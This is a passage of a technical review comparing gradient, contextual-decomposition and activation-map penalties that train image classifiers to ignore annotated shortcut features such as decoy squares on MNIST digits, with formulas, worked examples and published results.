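# Gradient, contextual-decomposition and activation-map penalties for removing shortcuts from neural networks: a comparison

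## Shortcuts, annotation masks and the penalty added to the loss

An image classifier is a neural network that takes the pixel values of a picture and outputs a probability for each possible label. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong those probabilities are, over a large set of labelled pictures. Training does not specify which part of a picture should matter, so a network can lower its loss by relying on a shortcut, and often does. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the task.

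Explanation penalties are one remedy for shortcuts. Someone marks the shortcut in each training picture, a formula estimates how much each part contributes to the network's output, and the loss goes up whenever the formula gives importance to the marked part. The estimates mainly come from gradients of the output, contextual decomposition, or maps of the activity inside the network's layers.

### A grey square in the corner

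*Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) introduced a test case that has become standard. It adds a grey square of 4 by 4 pixels to a random corner of each picture in MNIST, a collection of small pictures of handwritten digits. In the training pictures, the shade of the square depends on the digit *y* by the rule 255 − 25*y*, where 255 is white. A 0 has a white square, a 3 has a light grey one (180) and a 9 has one that is nearly black (30). A network can therefore classify the training pictures correctly by either the shape of the digit or the shade of the square.

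Their network classified 99.6% of the training pictures correctly, but only 55% of the test pictures, where the shade of the square was random. The same architecture, trained and tested on digits without squares, scored 98% in training and 96% on the test. The squares therefore raised training accuracy slightly and lowered test accuracy by about 41 percentage points. Guessing would give about 10%, so the network had also learned something about digit shapes, but in one of the published examples it labels a 7 as a 3 because of the square in the corner.

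The fault shows up only because Ross and colleagues randomised the shades. Researchers usually split one collection at random into training and test sets, which would leave the same telltale squares in both. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) shows the same problem with a simpler task, telling stars from moons. In its training data, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A network could sort them by shape, by location, or by counting white pixels, since the moons are smaller. All three rules would pass a test drawn from the same data, so a high score wouldn't show which one the network had learned. When the researchers moved the shapes around, their network did no better than guessing, which meant that it had learned location.

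Natural data contain shortcuts as well. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, used a public set of skin-lesion photographs in which about half of the benign cases have a colourful patch beside the lesion and none of the malignant ones do. A network trained on these photographs learns to treat the patch as a sign that the lesion is benign. Collecting more pictures won't necessarily solve the problem, as Geirhos and colleagues argue that large data sets usually contain many shortcuts too.

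Papers on this problem use different terms, including confounders, decoys, spurious correlations and "Clever Hans" behaviour, named after a horse that seemed to understand language but was picking up cues from its questioners' faces. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) uses "shortcut" only once a model relies on the irrelevant feature, while Geirhos and colleagues apply the word to the decision rule. For work with annotations, the most convenient meaning is the feature itself, because a person can point to a feature.

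### The mask and the shared objective

The annotation is a mask, a grid the size of the picture with a 1 at each irrelevant pixel and a 0 everywhere else. For a 28 by 28 MNIST digit with a 4 by 4 grey square in one corner, the mask has 16 ones and 768 zeros. Drawing masks by hand takes a lot of work, but a program can do it when the shortcut is easy to recognise. Rieger and colleagues, for example, split each lesion photograph into segments and picked out those whose colour was far from skin tone.

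A mask records a judgement about which parts of an image are relevant to the task, and that judgement cannot be made from the image alone. Steinmann and colleagues give the example of sorting land birds from water birds, where the background is irrelevant if the aim is to classify the bird but relevant if the aim is to classify its habitat. Rieger and colleagues warn that the method will produce a wrong model if the annotations are wrong, just as it would if the labels were wrong.

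As Zhang, Williams and Toni (2023) stress in *Targeted Activation Penalties Help CNNs Ignore Spurious Signals*, the network still receives the whole picture, including the square, and the mask only defines where the penalty applies. Ross and colleagues preferred this to cutting out the marked pixels because human annotations may be imprecise, and a soft penalty on a wrongly marked pixel does less damage than deleting it.

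The other ingredient is an explanation of the prediction. In this literature that means a list of numbers, one for each pixel or region, which estimates how much the pixel or region mattered to the output for one particular picture. Write *E*(*f*, *x*) for the scores that an explanation method assigns to picture *x* under network *f*. With labels *y*, masks *M* and *N* training pictures, the quantity to minimise is

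$$
\sum_{n=1}^{N} \ell\big(f(x_n),\,y_n\big)\;+\;\lambda \sum_{n=1}^{N} \big\lVert M_n \odot E(f,x_n)\big\rVert^2
$$

*Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) gives nearly the same formula, with an extra term for the size of the weights. The first sum is the ordinary classification loss. In the second, ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. For a picture of a 7, multiplying by the mask sets the scores of the 768 unmarked pixels to zero and keeps those of the 16 in the corner, which the formula then squares and adds up. If all 16 scores are zero, the picture adds only its classification loss. A large score in the corner raises the total, and the next training step changes the weights to reduce it.

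The penalty weight λ sets how much the penalty counts relative to the classification loss. At λ = 0, training gives the unpenalised model. If λ is far too large, the classification loss hardly counts, and Ross and colleagues found that the network then does no better than guessing. A mask of all zeros also removes the penalty. With a mask of all ones, the penalty of Ross and colleagues discourages sensitivity to every pixel. This is an old general-purpose technique that can improve test accuracy without any knowledge of the shortcut.

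The penalty can fall for several reasons. The network may have stopped using the corner, as intended. It may also have become less sensitive to the whole picture, since shrinking every score shrinks the marked ones too; Heo and colleagues observed this side effect when the scores were not well normalised. Or the scores may have changed more than the behaviour they are supposed to describe. Rieger and colleagues state openly that the scheme assumes a truthful explanation method. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, consider that assumption weak enough to make ordinary importance scores a poor signal to optimise, and propose an objective that also makes the explanation more stable.

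### What differs between the methods

*A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) compared six methods and wrote five of them as versions of one objective, a prediction error plus λ times an explanation error. The sixth adds corrected images to the training data. The penalties differ mainly in which explanation goes into the added term. Some details of the arithmetic also vary, such as whether the formula squares the scores or adds up their absolute values, but the choice of explanation determines what the penalty can detect and how much computation it needs.

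| Method | Explanation inside the added term | Pixels the mask marks | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRR, "right for the right reasons" (Heo and colleagues call it Grad-Reg) | Gradient of the output with respect to each input pixel | Irrelevant | Penalty |
| RBR, "right for better reasons" | Input gradients multiplied by influence functions | Irrelevant | Penalty |
| CDEP, contextual decomposition explanation penalisation | Part of the output that a layer-by-layer decomposition assigns to the marked region | Irrelevant | Penalty |
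| Grad-CAM penalty, or RRR-G | Coarse heat map from a convolutional layer's activations and gradients | Irrelevant | Penalty |
| TAP, targeted activation penalty | Raw activations of convolutional layers | Irrelevant | Penalty |
| HINT, human importance-aware network tuning | Grad-CAM heat map, in the comparison by Friedrich and colleagues | Relevant | Reward |

Unlike the other methods in the table, HINT uses a mask that covers the digit instead of the square, and its term rewards the network for giving the digit high importance.

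A gradient measures how much the output would change if a pixel changed slightly. Ross and colleagues considered both rewarding large gradients on relevant pixels and penalising gradients on irrelevant ones. They chose to penalise because the gradient on an irrelevant pixel has an obvious target, zero. The target for a relevant pixel is harder to set. When a network is sure that a clear 7 is a 7, small changes to the stroke hardly change the output, so the gradient there ought to be small, and nobody knows in advance how large a reward should make it. Friedrich and colleagues add that, in practice, people usually find it easier to name a wrong reason than to list the right ones.

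Neither kind of feedback guarantees a sound model. A network that stops using the grey square can switch to another shortcut that nobody has marked, and one rewarded for using the digit can raise the digit's scores while still using the square beside it. Friedrich and colleagues therefore recommend combining the two.

### Measuring whether it worked

The most direct measure is accuracy on a decorrelated test set, where the shortcut is absent or no longer matches the label. Ross and colleagues randomised the shade of the square, while Friedrich and colleagues left lesion photographs with patches out of the test set. The first test is harsher, because a square of the wrong shade pushes a network that relies on it towards a wrong answer, whereas a missing patch only removes a cue. Zhang and colleagues test each model twice, once with the matching shortcut and once with a shuffled one, and report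 the change. A network that ignores the shortcut should give the same output both times.

A drop in accuracy from the matching test set to the decorrelated one is good evidence that the network uses the shortcut. A high score on the decorrelated set is weaker evidence of a sound model, since the test covers only shortcuts that are already known. A gain in accuracy doesn't establish its cause either, since general smoothing could produce one. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, point out that the matching test set still rewards use of the shortcut, so an improved model can score lower on it.

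Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy in any group when test pictures are grouped by label and shortcut. It can reveal failures that average accuracy hides. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, measured it on photographs of water birds and land birds pasted onto water or land backgrounds. Only 56 of their 4,795 training pictures showed a water bird on land. An ordinary network's accuracy was 97.3% on average and 60.0% in its worst group.

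Worst-group accuracy depends heavily on how the researchers define the groups. Heo and colleagues group lesion photographs by label and patch together, but their decoy digits are grouped only by digit, so worst-group accuracy there is the accuracy on the hardest digit. The measure can also miss variation within a group. In an experiment in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), one method with excellent worst-group accuracy lost about 34.7% when the mix of pictures inside the smallest group changed.

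Both of these measures concern answers. The wrong-reason score, which Friedrich and colleagues introduced, concerns explanations:

$$
\mathrm{WR}(x,M)=\frac{\mathrm{sum}\big(b_\alpha(\mathrm{norm}^{+}(E(f,x)))\odot M\big)}{\mathrm{sum}(M)}
$$

The score is the percentage of masked pixels whose importance exceeds a threshold α, and lower is better. To compute it, negative importance scores are set to zero and the rest are scaled to run from 0 to 1 (norm⁺). Each pixel then becomes a 1 if it exceeds α and a 0 if it does not (b_α), and the score is the share of masked pixels that are 1. The average importance score over all the test explanations can serve as α. If 4 of the 16 pixels in the grey square pass the threshold, the score is 25%.

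Because of the scaling, the score reflects where importance lies within a picture more than its total amount. The score also depends on the explanation method that produces *E*, and a network trained to lower one kind of score has an advantage when it is evaluated with the same kind. Friedrich and colleagues warn that even a model with a score of zero may still use the wrong evidence.

Plausibility asks the complementary question, how well an explanation agrees with what people marked as relevant. Dembinsky and colleagues measure it mainly by Importance Mass, the share of all importance that falls inside the region *R* of the relevant object:

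$$
\mathrm{IM}=\frac{\sum_{i\in R}|E_i|}{\sum_{i}|E_i|}
$$

An explanation that spreads importance evenly over the picture gets a plausibility score equal to the fraction of the picture the object fills, so raw scores mean little without the unpenalised model's score for comparison. An explanation that highlights only blank background does well on the wrong-reason score and badly on plausibility, so one score is not the reverse of the other.

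The larger limitation is that an explanation can convince people while misdescribing the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) separates plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the way the model reaches its output. The distinction matters for these penalties because training pushes the explanation directly towards the annotation. *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019) found no strong link between moving importance towards expert-marked regions and better accuracy on shifted data.

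Dembinsky and colleagues therefore add two checks. The first, which they call foreground preference, is the network's accuracy on pictures that contain only the object minus its accuracy on pictures that contain only the shortcut. The second tests faithfulness by altering pixels in order of their importance scores. If the scores describe the model well, altering the top-ranked pixels should change the prediction sooner than altering the bottom-ranked ones. Passing this test does not show that the network uses the right evidence, because a faithful explanation of a network that relies on the grey square will highlight that square.

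None of these measures shows whether a mask marking random or irrelevant pixels would have helped as much as a correct one. A random-annotation control tests this by repeating the training with such masks. In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) found that meaningless annotations helped HINT just as much as correct ones in answering questions about pictures.

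## Penalising input gradients

RRR uses the slope of the network's output with respect to each input pixel as its explanation. With *n* running over pictures, *d* over pixels, *k* over classes and *i* over the network's weights θ, Ross and colleagues minimise

$$
\sum_{n}\sum_{k}-y_{nk}\log\hat y_{nk}\;+\;\lambda\sum_{n}\sum_{d}\Big(M_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\log\hat y_{nk}\Big)^{2}\;+\;\lambda_2\sum_i\theta_i^2
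$$

The first term is the classification loss, cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives the correct class. The last term is weight decay, a small penalty on every weight in the network. The middle term is the explanation penalty, which scores each pixel by the gradient, with respect to that pixel, of the sum of the logarithms of all the class probabilities. Because the loss contains this gradient, each training step has to differentiate through it (double backpropagation), which makes RRR slower than ordinary training.

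Ross and colleagues chose log-probabilities because they worked best in practice. A two-class example suggests why. Suppose the network's score is linear, with weight *w* on some pixel, and it gives the first class a probability *p*. The slope of *p* with respect to that pixel is *p*(1 − *p*)*w*. At *p* = 0.99 this is only about 0.01*w*, so a penalty on it would almost vanish for pictures the network classifies confidently. The slope of log *p* + log(1 − *p*) is (1 − 2*p*)*w*, or −0.98*w* at the same point. But this slope is zero at *p* = 0.5 whatever the weight, so a penalty on it would vanish there.

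### What the penalty does to a linear model

In a linear model, the gradient with respect to an input is that input's weight. Suppose a model predicts a number *y* from two inputs: a noisy measurement *s* of the digit's shape, and a shortcut *c* that equals *y* exactly in the training data. Its output is *as* + *bc*. The gradient with respect to *c* is *b* whatever the values of *s* and *c*, so the RRR penalty is λ*b*², which depends only on the shortcut's weight.

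Let the model minimise squared error, let *y*² average 1, and let the noise in *s* have a variance of 0.1. The average loss is then

$$
(1-a-b)^2+0.1\,a^2+\lambda b^2
$$

Without the penalty, the best choice is *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, because the shortcut is the cleaner signal. With the penalty, *b*/*a* = 0.1/λ at the minimum. At λ = 0.1 both weights are 0.48. At λ = 1 the shape has a weight of 0.83 and the shortcut 0.08, and at λ = 10 they are 0.90 and 0.01. Ordinary weight decay, which applies λ equally to both weights, instead gives *b*/*a* = (0.1 + λ)/λ. This ratio is above 1 for every λ, so the shortcut always keeps the larger weight.

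The small networks of Ross and colleagues behaved similarly. One of their data sets consists of 5 by 5 colour pictures in which two rules separate the classes equally well. One rule is whether the four corners share a colour, and the other is whether the three top-middle pixels all have different colours. An ordinary network learned the corner rule every time. A network with a penalty on the corners learned the other rule, and over a wide range of λ it used a mixture of the two. Switching rules required masks for about 1,000 pictures (5% of the data), or for only 50 when every training batch included some of them.

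"Right for the Right Reasons" also tests the method without annotations. It trains an unpenalised model, marks the inputs with the largest gradients, trains a second model with a penalty on those inputs, and repeats the process. On the decoy digits, one round was enough to match the accuracy of the same network on clean digits. Someone still has to inspect the models and decide which one uses sensible evidence. In some cases, the models from the last rounds relied on the decoy squares again.

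### Zero slope at every training picture

A gradient describes the output only in the immediate neighbourhood of one input. That is enough for a linear model, whose slope is the same everywhere, but a neural network can be flat at each training picture and steep in between. Take the function

$$
f(x)=3x^2-2x^3,\qquad f'(x)=6x(1-x)
$$

where *x* is 1 if a lesion photograph contains a coloured patch and 0 if it doesn't, and the training data contain no other values. The slope is zero at both 0 and 1, so the RRR penalty is zero for every training picture, however large λ is. Yet the output moves from *f*(0) = 0 to *f*(1) = 1, which means that the patch decides the answer completely. All of the change happens at values that no photograph has. At *x* = 0.5, a half-faded patch, the slope is 1.5.

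A gradient penalty could also fail on the decoy digits. Their squares come in only ten shades of grey, so a network's output could change between those shades but stay flat at each one. The input gradient there would be zero even though the network relied on the shade.

Ross and colleagues acknowledge that input gradients can be zero far from the decision boundary. Erion, Janizek and colleagues call this problem saturation in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019). Common network components, such as the sigmoid function, have long flat stretches where the gradient is zero even for a feature that matters.

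How far a network can do this depends on how sharply its output can bend. Suppose the slope is zero at 0 and at 1, and the second derivative never exceeds *c* in size. Then the slope at *x* is at most *cx*, from the condition at 0, and at most *c*(1 − *x*), from the condition at 1, so the output can rise by at most *c*/4 between the two points. A rise of 1 therefore needs a second derivative of at least 4 in size somewhere, and the function above reaches 6. A zero slope at the training pictures limits the use of the shortcut if something else in the training keeps the function smooth, but guarantees very little otherwise.

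### The smoothing that RRR relies on

Heo and colleagues make this argument formally for a regression task with two inputs, the second of which is the shortcut. They use a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions. Its length scales set how far one has to move along each input before the function changes much. To imitate a perfectly successful RRR penalty, they add the information that the slope with respect to the shortcut is zero at every training point. They then show that moving the shortcut by δ changes the inferred function by

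$$
f(x+[0,\delta])-f(x)\;\ge\;\frac{2\delta\alpha}{\beta}\,\Theta\big(x_1^2x_2^6+\delta x_1^2x_2^5\big)
$$

Here α and β are the parameters of the prior on the length scales, α/β is the average inverse squared length scale, and Θ denotes order of magnitude. The output therefore still changes with the shortcut, by an amount that grows with δ and α/β. Making this change small requires a very small α/β, which means long length scales and very smooth functions.

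Smoothing the network's response to the shortcut alone would do no harm, but neural networks have no separate smoothing control for each input. The usual control, weight decay, also smooths the response to the digit.

The theorem is more informative about how the effect scales than about its size in any particular case. Its proof assumes that δ is much smaller than the distance to the training points, uses an approximation at one step, and leaves the constants unspecified. Heo and colleagues also give a version for a neural network with one hidden layer, in which the change in the output is proportional to the sum of the squared weights. That proof ends with an upper bound, so it shows that small weights are enough to limit the effect, but not that they are necessary.

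In a toy experiment, they trained a three-layer network on points in a plane. The network should ignore the vertical coordinate, so the boundary between the classes should be a pair of vertical lines. With RRR and no weight decay, the boundary was nearly vertical at each training point but curved between the points. With a weight decay of 1, it straightened out.

For comparison, Heo and colleagues used IBP-Ex, which they built from interval bound propagation. It allows the masked inputs to take any value in a range, calculates layer by layer a range that must contain every possible output, and trains the network to be right even in the worst case. IBP-Ex produced nearly vertical lines without weight decay. This matches their proof that robust training of this kind caps the change in the output, and that better training lowers the cap without extra smoothing.

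The evidence that RRR also dampens useful features comes from a harder version of the decoy digits, in which the decoy fills half of the picture. The measurements were the median size of the gradient on the decoy half and the median ratio of that size to the gradient's size on the digit half, both taken over the training pictures.

| | Gradient on the decoy half | Ratio of decoy half to digit half |
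|---|---|---|
| RRR | 0.0023 | 0.26 |
| IBP-Ex | 6.7 | 0.05 |

RRR made the gradient on the decoy tiny, but the gradient on the digit was only four times as large. Dividing the first column by the second puts the digit gradient at roughly 0.009, against about 134 for IBP-Ex. Heo and colleagues attribute this to over-smoothing. Their heat maps for plant leaves also suggest over-smoothing, since the pixels that mattered to the RRR model were all on the leaf but covered only a small part of it.

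These figures are only suggestive. The size of a gradient depends on the scale of the network's outputs, which can differ a lot between two training methods, and no values are reported for an unpenalised model. The weight decay for RRR was also tuned over a range that went up to 10, so some of the flattening may come from weight decay rather than the penalty. The measurements do support combining the two methods, because IBP-Ex keeps the response to the digit and RRR suppresses what is left of the decoy. The combination did far better on these digits than either method alone.

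### RBR: multiplying by an influence term

Shao, Skryagin and colleagues (2021), in *Right for Better Reasons*, keep the gradient but multiply it by a second quantity, which they take from influence functions. An influence function estimates how a trained model would change if one training example counted slightly more or looked slightly different. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017) notes that the calculation needs expensive second derivatives. One of the expensive parts is the inverse of the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the loss curves as the weights change. Shao and colleagues replace that matrix with the identity, which removes it from the formula. Their penalty is

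$$
\lambda\sum_n\sum_d\Big(M_{nd}\;I_{nd}\;\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k\log\hat y_{nk}\Big)^2,\qquad I_{nd}=\sum_j\frac{\partial^2\ell_n}{\partial x_{nd}\,\partial\theta_j}
$$

where ℓ is the classification loss for one picture. The new factor *I* measures how much a change to pixel *d* would alter the update that the picture makes to the network's weights. A pixel therefore incurs a large penalty only if it affects both the output and the learning.

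Multiplication has a drawback that the paper doesn't discuss. If the gradient is exactly zero, the product is also zero, so RBR, like RRR, doesn't penalise the function 3*x*² − 2*x*³. Shao and colleagues allow mask entries of −1 for features that the model should use, but the published formula squares the mask along with everything else, so a −1 has the same effect as a 1.

In their experiments on decoy digits, RBR reached good test accuracy in fewer passes through the data than RRR, although its whole run took nine minutes and RRR's took seven. They also tested both methods on photographs of horses and dogs, where the unpenalised network relied on a source tag in the corner, and on pictures of healthy and diseased leaves, where it relied on the background. They measured accuracy after scrambling the masked pixels, when a sound model should still do well, and again after scrambling everything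 else, when it should do badly.

| | Unpenalised | RRR | RBR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horses and dogs, masked pixels scrambled | 71% | 81% | 84% |
| Horses and dogs, everything else scrambled | 74% | 65% | 76% |
| Leaves, masked pixels scrambled | 50% | 54% | 62% |
| Leaves, everything else scrambled | 70% | 54% | 51% |

RBR did best on both leaf tests. On horses and dogs the result is less clear than Shao and colleagues suggest. When only the tag area was intact, RBR was still right 76% of the time, slightly more often than the unpenalised network, while RRR fell to 65%. By their own reasoning, lower accuracy is better on that test, so RRR did better. In Friedrich and colleagues' later comparison, RBR and RRR were within two points of each other on decoy digits and clothing images, and RBR was almost eight points behind RRR on skin lesions.

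### Expected gradients: averaging along a path

Expected gradients addresses the locality problem by using slopes between inputs as well as at them. It extends integrated gradients, which compares a picture *x* with a reference picture *x′*, often a completely black one. Integrated gradients blends the reference gradually into the picture, averages the slope for each pixel along the way, and multiplies that average by the difference between the pixel's two values. The scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the two pictures, a property called completeness. For *f*(*x*) = 3*x*² − 2*x*³, with 0 as the reference and 1 as the input, the average slope is 1, so the score is also 1 and fully shows the use of the shortcut that RRR missed.

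A black reference causes trouble of its own, because a black pixel doesn't differ from it and always scores zero. Among the decoy digits, the white square on a 0 would score 8.5 times as much as the nearly black one on a 9 for the same average slope. Erion and colleagues avoid choosing a reference by averaging over the training data *D*:

$$
\mathrm{EG}_i(x)=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D,\;\alpha\sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i-x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]
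$$

α is a random position on the path between the two photographs. If half of the training photographs have a patch, a photograph with a patch scores 1 against the references without one and 0 against the others, so its expected gradient is 0.5. A squared penalty would be 0.25, whereas RRR's was zero.

Integrated gradients usually needs between 20 and 300 gradient calculations per picture, which is too slow for training. Erion and colleagues draw a single random reference and a single α for each picture, and rely on the many training steps to average out the noise. This adds one gradient calculation per step. Squaring one noisy estimate gives a larger penalty on average than squaring the true value (0.6 instead of 0.25 in the patch example), and the average penalty is zero only if the slope is zero all along the path. That extra strictness is probably useful for removing a shortcut.

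In their main experiments, Erion and colleagues used expected gradients to encourage general properties, such as similar scores for neighbouring pixels. They did not test masks, so their results bear on shortcuts only indirectly. The results do show that the choice of explanation matters. When they predicted how leukaemia patients' cells would respond to drugs, an expected-gradients penalty that encouraged related genes to have similar scores improved the predictions. The same penalty on plain gradients gave no significant improvement over an ordinary network, and neither did a version with a scrambled map of gene relationships. On small colour photographs, encouraging similar scores for neighbouring pixels more than doubled accuracy under heavy noise but reduced accuracy on clean pictures from 93% to 85%.

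Heo and colleagues ran the one direct test of a path-based penalty on a shortcut. On their harder decoy digits, integrated gradients reached an average accuracy of 26.7%, compared with 72.5% for RRR. They used integrated gradients rather than the expected version and don't explain the gap, but the result shows that fixing the locality problem in theory does not guarantee a better penalty.

### Penalising the worst gradient nearby

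Ghitu and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the smoothing analysis, approach the problem by searching the neighbourhood of each picture. Their method, R4 ("robustly right for the right reasons"), minimises

$$
\ell(f(x),y)+\lambda\max_{\|\xi\|\le\epsilon}\big\|M\odot\nabla_x f(x+M\odot\xi)\big\|_2
$$

The penalty is the largest masked gradient over all changes ξ to the masked pixels up to a size ε. In the patch example, if the search stays between 0 and 1, the largest slope is 0.54 for ε = 0.1 and the full 1.5 for ε = 0.5. R4 would therefore penalise the function, whereas RRR would not.

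If the masked gradient stays below some value δ* throughout the neighbourhood, changing the masked pixels can't change the output much. Ghitu and colleagues give a bound of δ*ε(1 + ε/2) on this change. One step of their proof is wrong in general, since a small gradient does not imply a small second derivative. Their bound still holds, because a slope of at most δ* over a distance of at most ε can't change the output by more than δ*ε.

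Finding the exact maximum is infeasible for a real network, so R4 has three approximate versions. Rand-R4 tries random changes and keeps the worst. Adv-R4 searches for the worst change step by step, as an adversarial attack does. Cert-R4 uses interval bound propagation to calculate an upper bound on the true maximum.

The published recipes for all three measure how much the gradient changes within the neighbourhood, not how large it is. Read literally, they would not penalise a linear model that relied entirely on the grey square, because its gradient never changes. Elsewhere, Ghitu and colleagues describe the aim as reducing both the RRR penalty and the gradient's instability, which would cover that case.

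They tested the method on six data sets. Three have artificial shortcuts: decoy digits, skin images with a coloured patch in a corner, and film reviews. In the training reviews, they put "spielberg" at the start of every positive review and "jonah" at the start of every negative one, then inserted one of the two words at random in the test reviews. The other three are the lesion photographs, the plant leaves, and Salient ImageNet, a set of everyday photographs. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, except for the last column, which gives relative core sensitivity. This score compares the damage done by noise in relevant and in irrelevant regions, and a higher value means less reliance on the irrelevant ones. Smooth-RRR is RRR with the gradient averaged over noisy copies of the picture.

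| Training | Decoy digits | Decoy skin images | Film reviews | Skin lesions | Plant leaves | Everyday photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpenalised | 22.4 | 48.4 | 0.1 | 51.7 | 52.5 | 48.5 |
| RRR | 85.4 | 68.3 | 64.7 | 63.0 | 64.8 | 51.6 |
| Smooth-RRR | 85.3 | 70.8 | 68.6 | 64.6 | 61.9 | 53.4 |
| IBP-Ex | 83.7 | 67.5 | – | 69.6 | 72.4 | – |
| IBP-Ex + RRR | 88.1 | 70.1 | – | 70.9 | 76.0 | – |
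| Rand-R4 | 88.9 | 69.5 | 74.0 | 78.2 | 66.5 | 62.4 |
| Adv-R4 | 89.5 | 70.5 | 83.0 | 66.7 | 79.2 | 68.5 |
| Cert-R4 | 94.7 | 78.1 | – | 71.5 | 82.3 | – |

A version of R4 comes first in every column, though not always the same version, and some of the leads are smaller than the variation between runs. On the lesion data, Cert-R4 leads IBP-Ex + RRR by 0.6 points, with a standard deviation of 9.2 between runs. On the leaf data, Rand-R4 barely beats RRR and has a standard deviation of 29. The comparison includes no contextual-decomposition, activation-map or RBR penalty, so it ranks R4 only against RRR and closely related methods.

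Ghitu and colleagues also measured how much the gradient could change when the pixels changed slightly, in the masked region and in the rest of the picture. On the lesions, these values were 0.42 and 0.45 for the unpenalised network and 0.0017 and 0.002 for RRR. RRR had flattened the response to the whole photograph, and average accuracy fell from 82.0% to 72.5%. Heo and colleagues had inferred the same side effect from their experiments on digits. On the leaves, however, RRR left both values in the thousands, about where they were without it. On the decoy digits, Cert-R4 reduced the masked value to 0.93 and kept the other at 39.4, compared with 4.35 and 7.7 for RRR. Cert-R4 has an advantage on this measure because its training minimises almost the same quantity.

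They also found that, on the decoy digits, removing the masks and changing nothing else hardly affected the worst-group accuracy of RRR, IBP-Ex and the other methods that used weight decay. Accuracy fell when they moved the weight decay away from its tuned value. They suspect that in many earlier methods weight decay accounts for most of the benefit, or is at least indispensable, which fits the smoothing theorem. A good RRR score on decoy digits is therefore weak evidence that the masks were responsible. Cert-R4, which they trained on these digits without weight decay, lost its accuracy only when there were no masks at all.

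They then repeated the test on the digits with weight decay scaled down in proportion to the masks. RRR and IBP-Ex got worse quickly as the number of masks fell, while Rand-R4 and Adv-R4 held up much better. They conclude that masks on 20% of the training examples are enough for R4. Faulty masks did more harm than missing ones. Enlarging the masks so that they covered part of the relevant region did the most damage, shifting them also hurt, and shrinking them had little effect. They recommend making masks accurate before adding more of them.

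Cert-R4 is practical only for small networks. Its best result on the digits came from a network with a single hidden layer, and accuracy dropped rapidly with more layers because the ranges that interval bound propagation calculates become too wide to be useful. There are no Cert-R4 results for the two large pretrained networks in the study, ResNet-18 for the everyday photographs and BERT for the film reviews. With three layers on the digits, Rand-R4 and Adv-R4 beat RRR and IBP-Ex by up to 40 points in worst-group accuracy.

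## Penalising contextual decomposition scores

RRR and its relatives measure how the output would respond if a marked pixel changed. CDEP instead estimates how much of the output came from the marked pixels, using contextual decomposition, which began as a tool for language models. *Beyond Word Importance* (Murdoch, Liu and Yu, 2018) used it to work out how much a phrase in a review contributed to the prediction of an LSTM, a network that reads text one word at a time. *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions* (Singh, Murdoch and Yu, 2018) extended it to image networks, and Rieger and colleagues turned the scores into a penalty.

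### Splitting every layer in two

Contextual decomposition splits the values in every layer of the network into β, the part due to a chosen group of pixels (such as the 16 pixels of the grey square), and γ, the part due to everything else. The two parts always add up to the layer's values. At the input, β is the picture with every pixel outside the group set to zero, and γ is the picture with the group set to zero. Each layer computes its β and γ from those of the layer before, and the last layer gives one β and one γ for each class. These add up to the class's logit, the raw score that softmax converts into a probability.

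A linear or convolutional layer multiplies its input by weights *W* and adds a constant *b*, the bias. The weights can act on β and γ separately. Call the two products *u* (the weights times the incoming β) and *v* (the weights times the incoming γ). The bias belongs to neither, so Singh and colleagues divide it in proportion to their sizes:

$$
\beta_i=u+\frac{|u|}{|u|+|v|}\,b,\qquad
\gamma_i=v+\frac{|v|}{|u|+|v|}\,b
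$$

A ReLU replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive values alone. Here β passes through the ReLU by itself, and γ takes whatever remains of the true output:

$$
\beta_i=\mathrm{ReLU}(\beta_{i-1}),\qquad
\gamma_i=\mathrm{ReLU}(\beta_{i-1}+\gamma_{i-1})-\mathrm{ReLU}(\beta_{i-1})
$$

A max-pooling layer keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. The rule finds the position where β + γ is largest and passes on β and γ from that position. Dropout, which randomly zeroes values during training, acts on β and γ separately.

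### A small network worked by hand

Suppose a picture has two pixels, both equal to 1. Pixel *c* is in the corner and belongs to the grey square, and pixel *s* is on the digit's stroke. The first hidden unit outputs ReLU(3*c* + *s* − 2) and the second outputs ReLU(2*c* − 4*s*). The logit for "7" is the sum of the two outputs, and the logit for the only other class, "3", is always 0. The group is the corner pixel.

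| | First unit: β | First unit: γ | First unit: total | Second unit: β | Second unit: γ | Second unit: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights times pixels | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | −4 | −2 |
| With the bias | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | −4 | −2 |
| After the ReLU | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | −2 | 0 |

In the first unit, the corner accounts for three quarters of the weighted input, so contextual decomposition assigns it three quarters of the bias of −2. Adding the two units' contributions gives β = 3.5 and γ = −1.5 for "7", which sum to a logit of 2.

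The second unit has a total input of −2, so it outputs zero and adds nothing to the prediction, yet its β is 2. The corner alone would have made the unit output 2, but the stroke cancelled that output. The decomposition records this as contributions of +2 from the corner and −2 from the stroke. A positive β on a unit that outputs zero therefore means that the group pushes the unit towards firing, but something else in the picture keeps it from firing.

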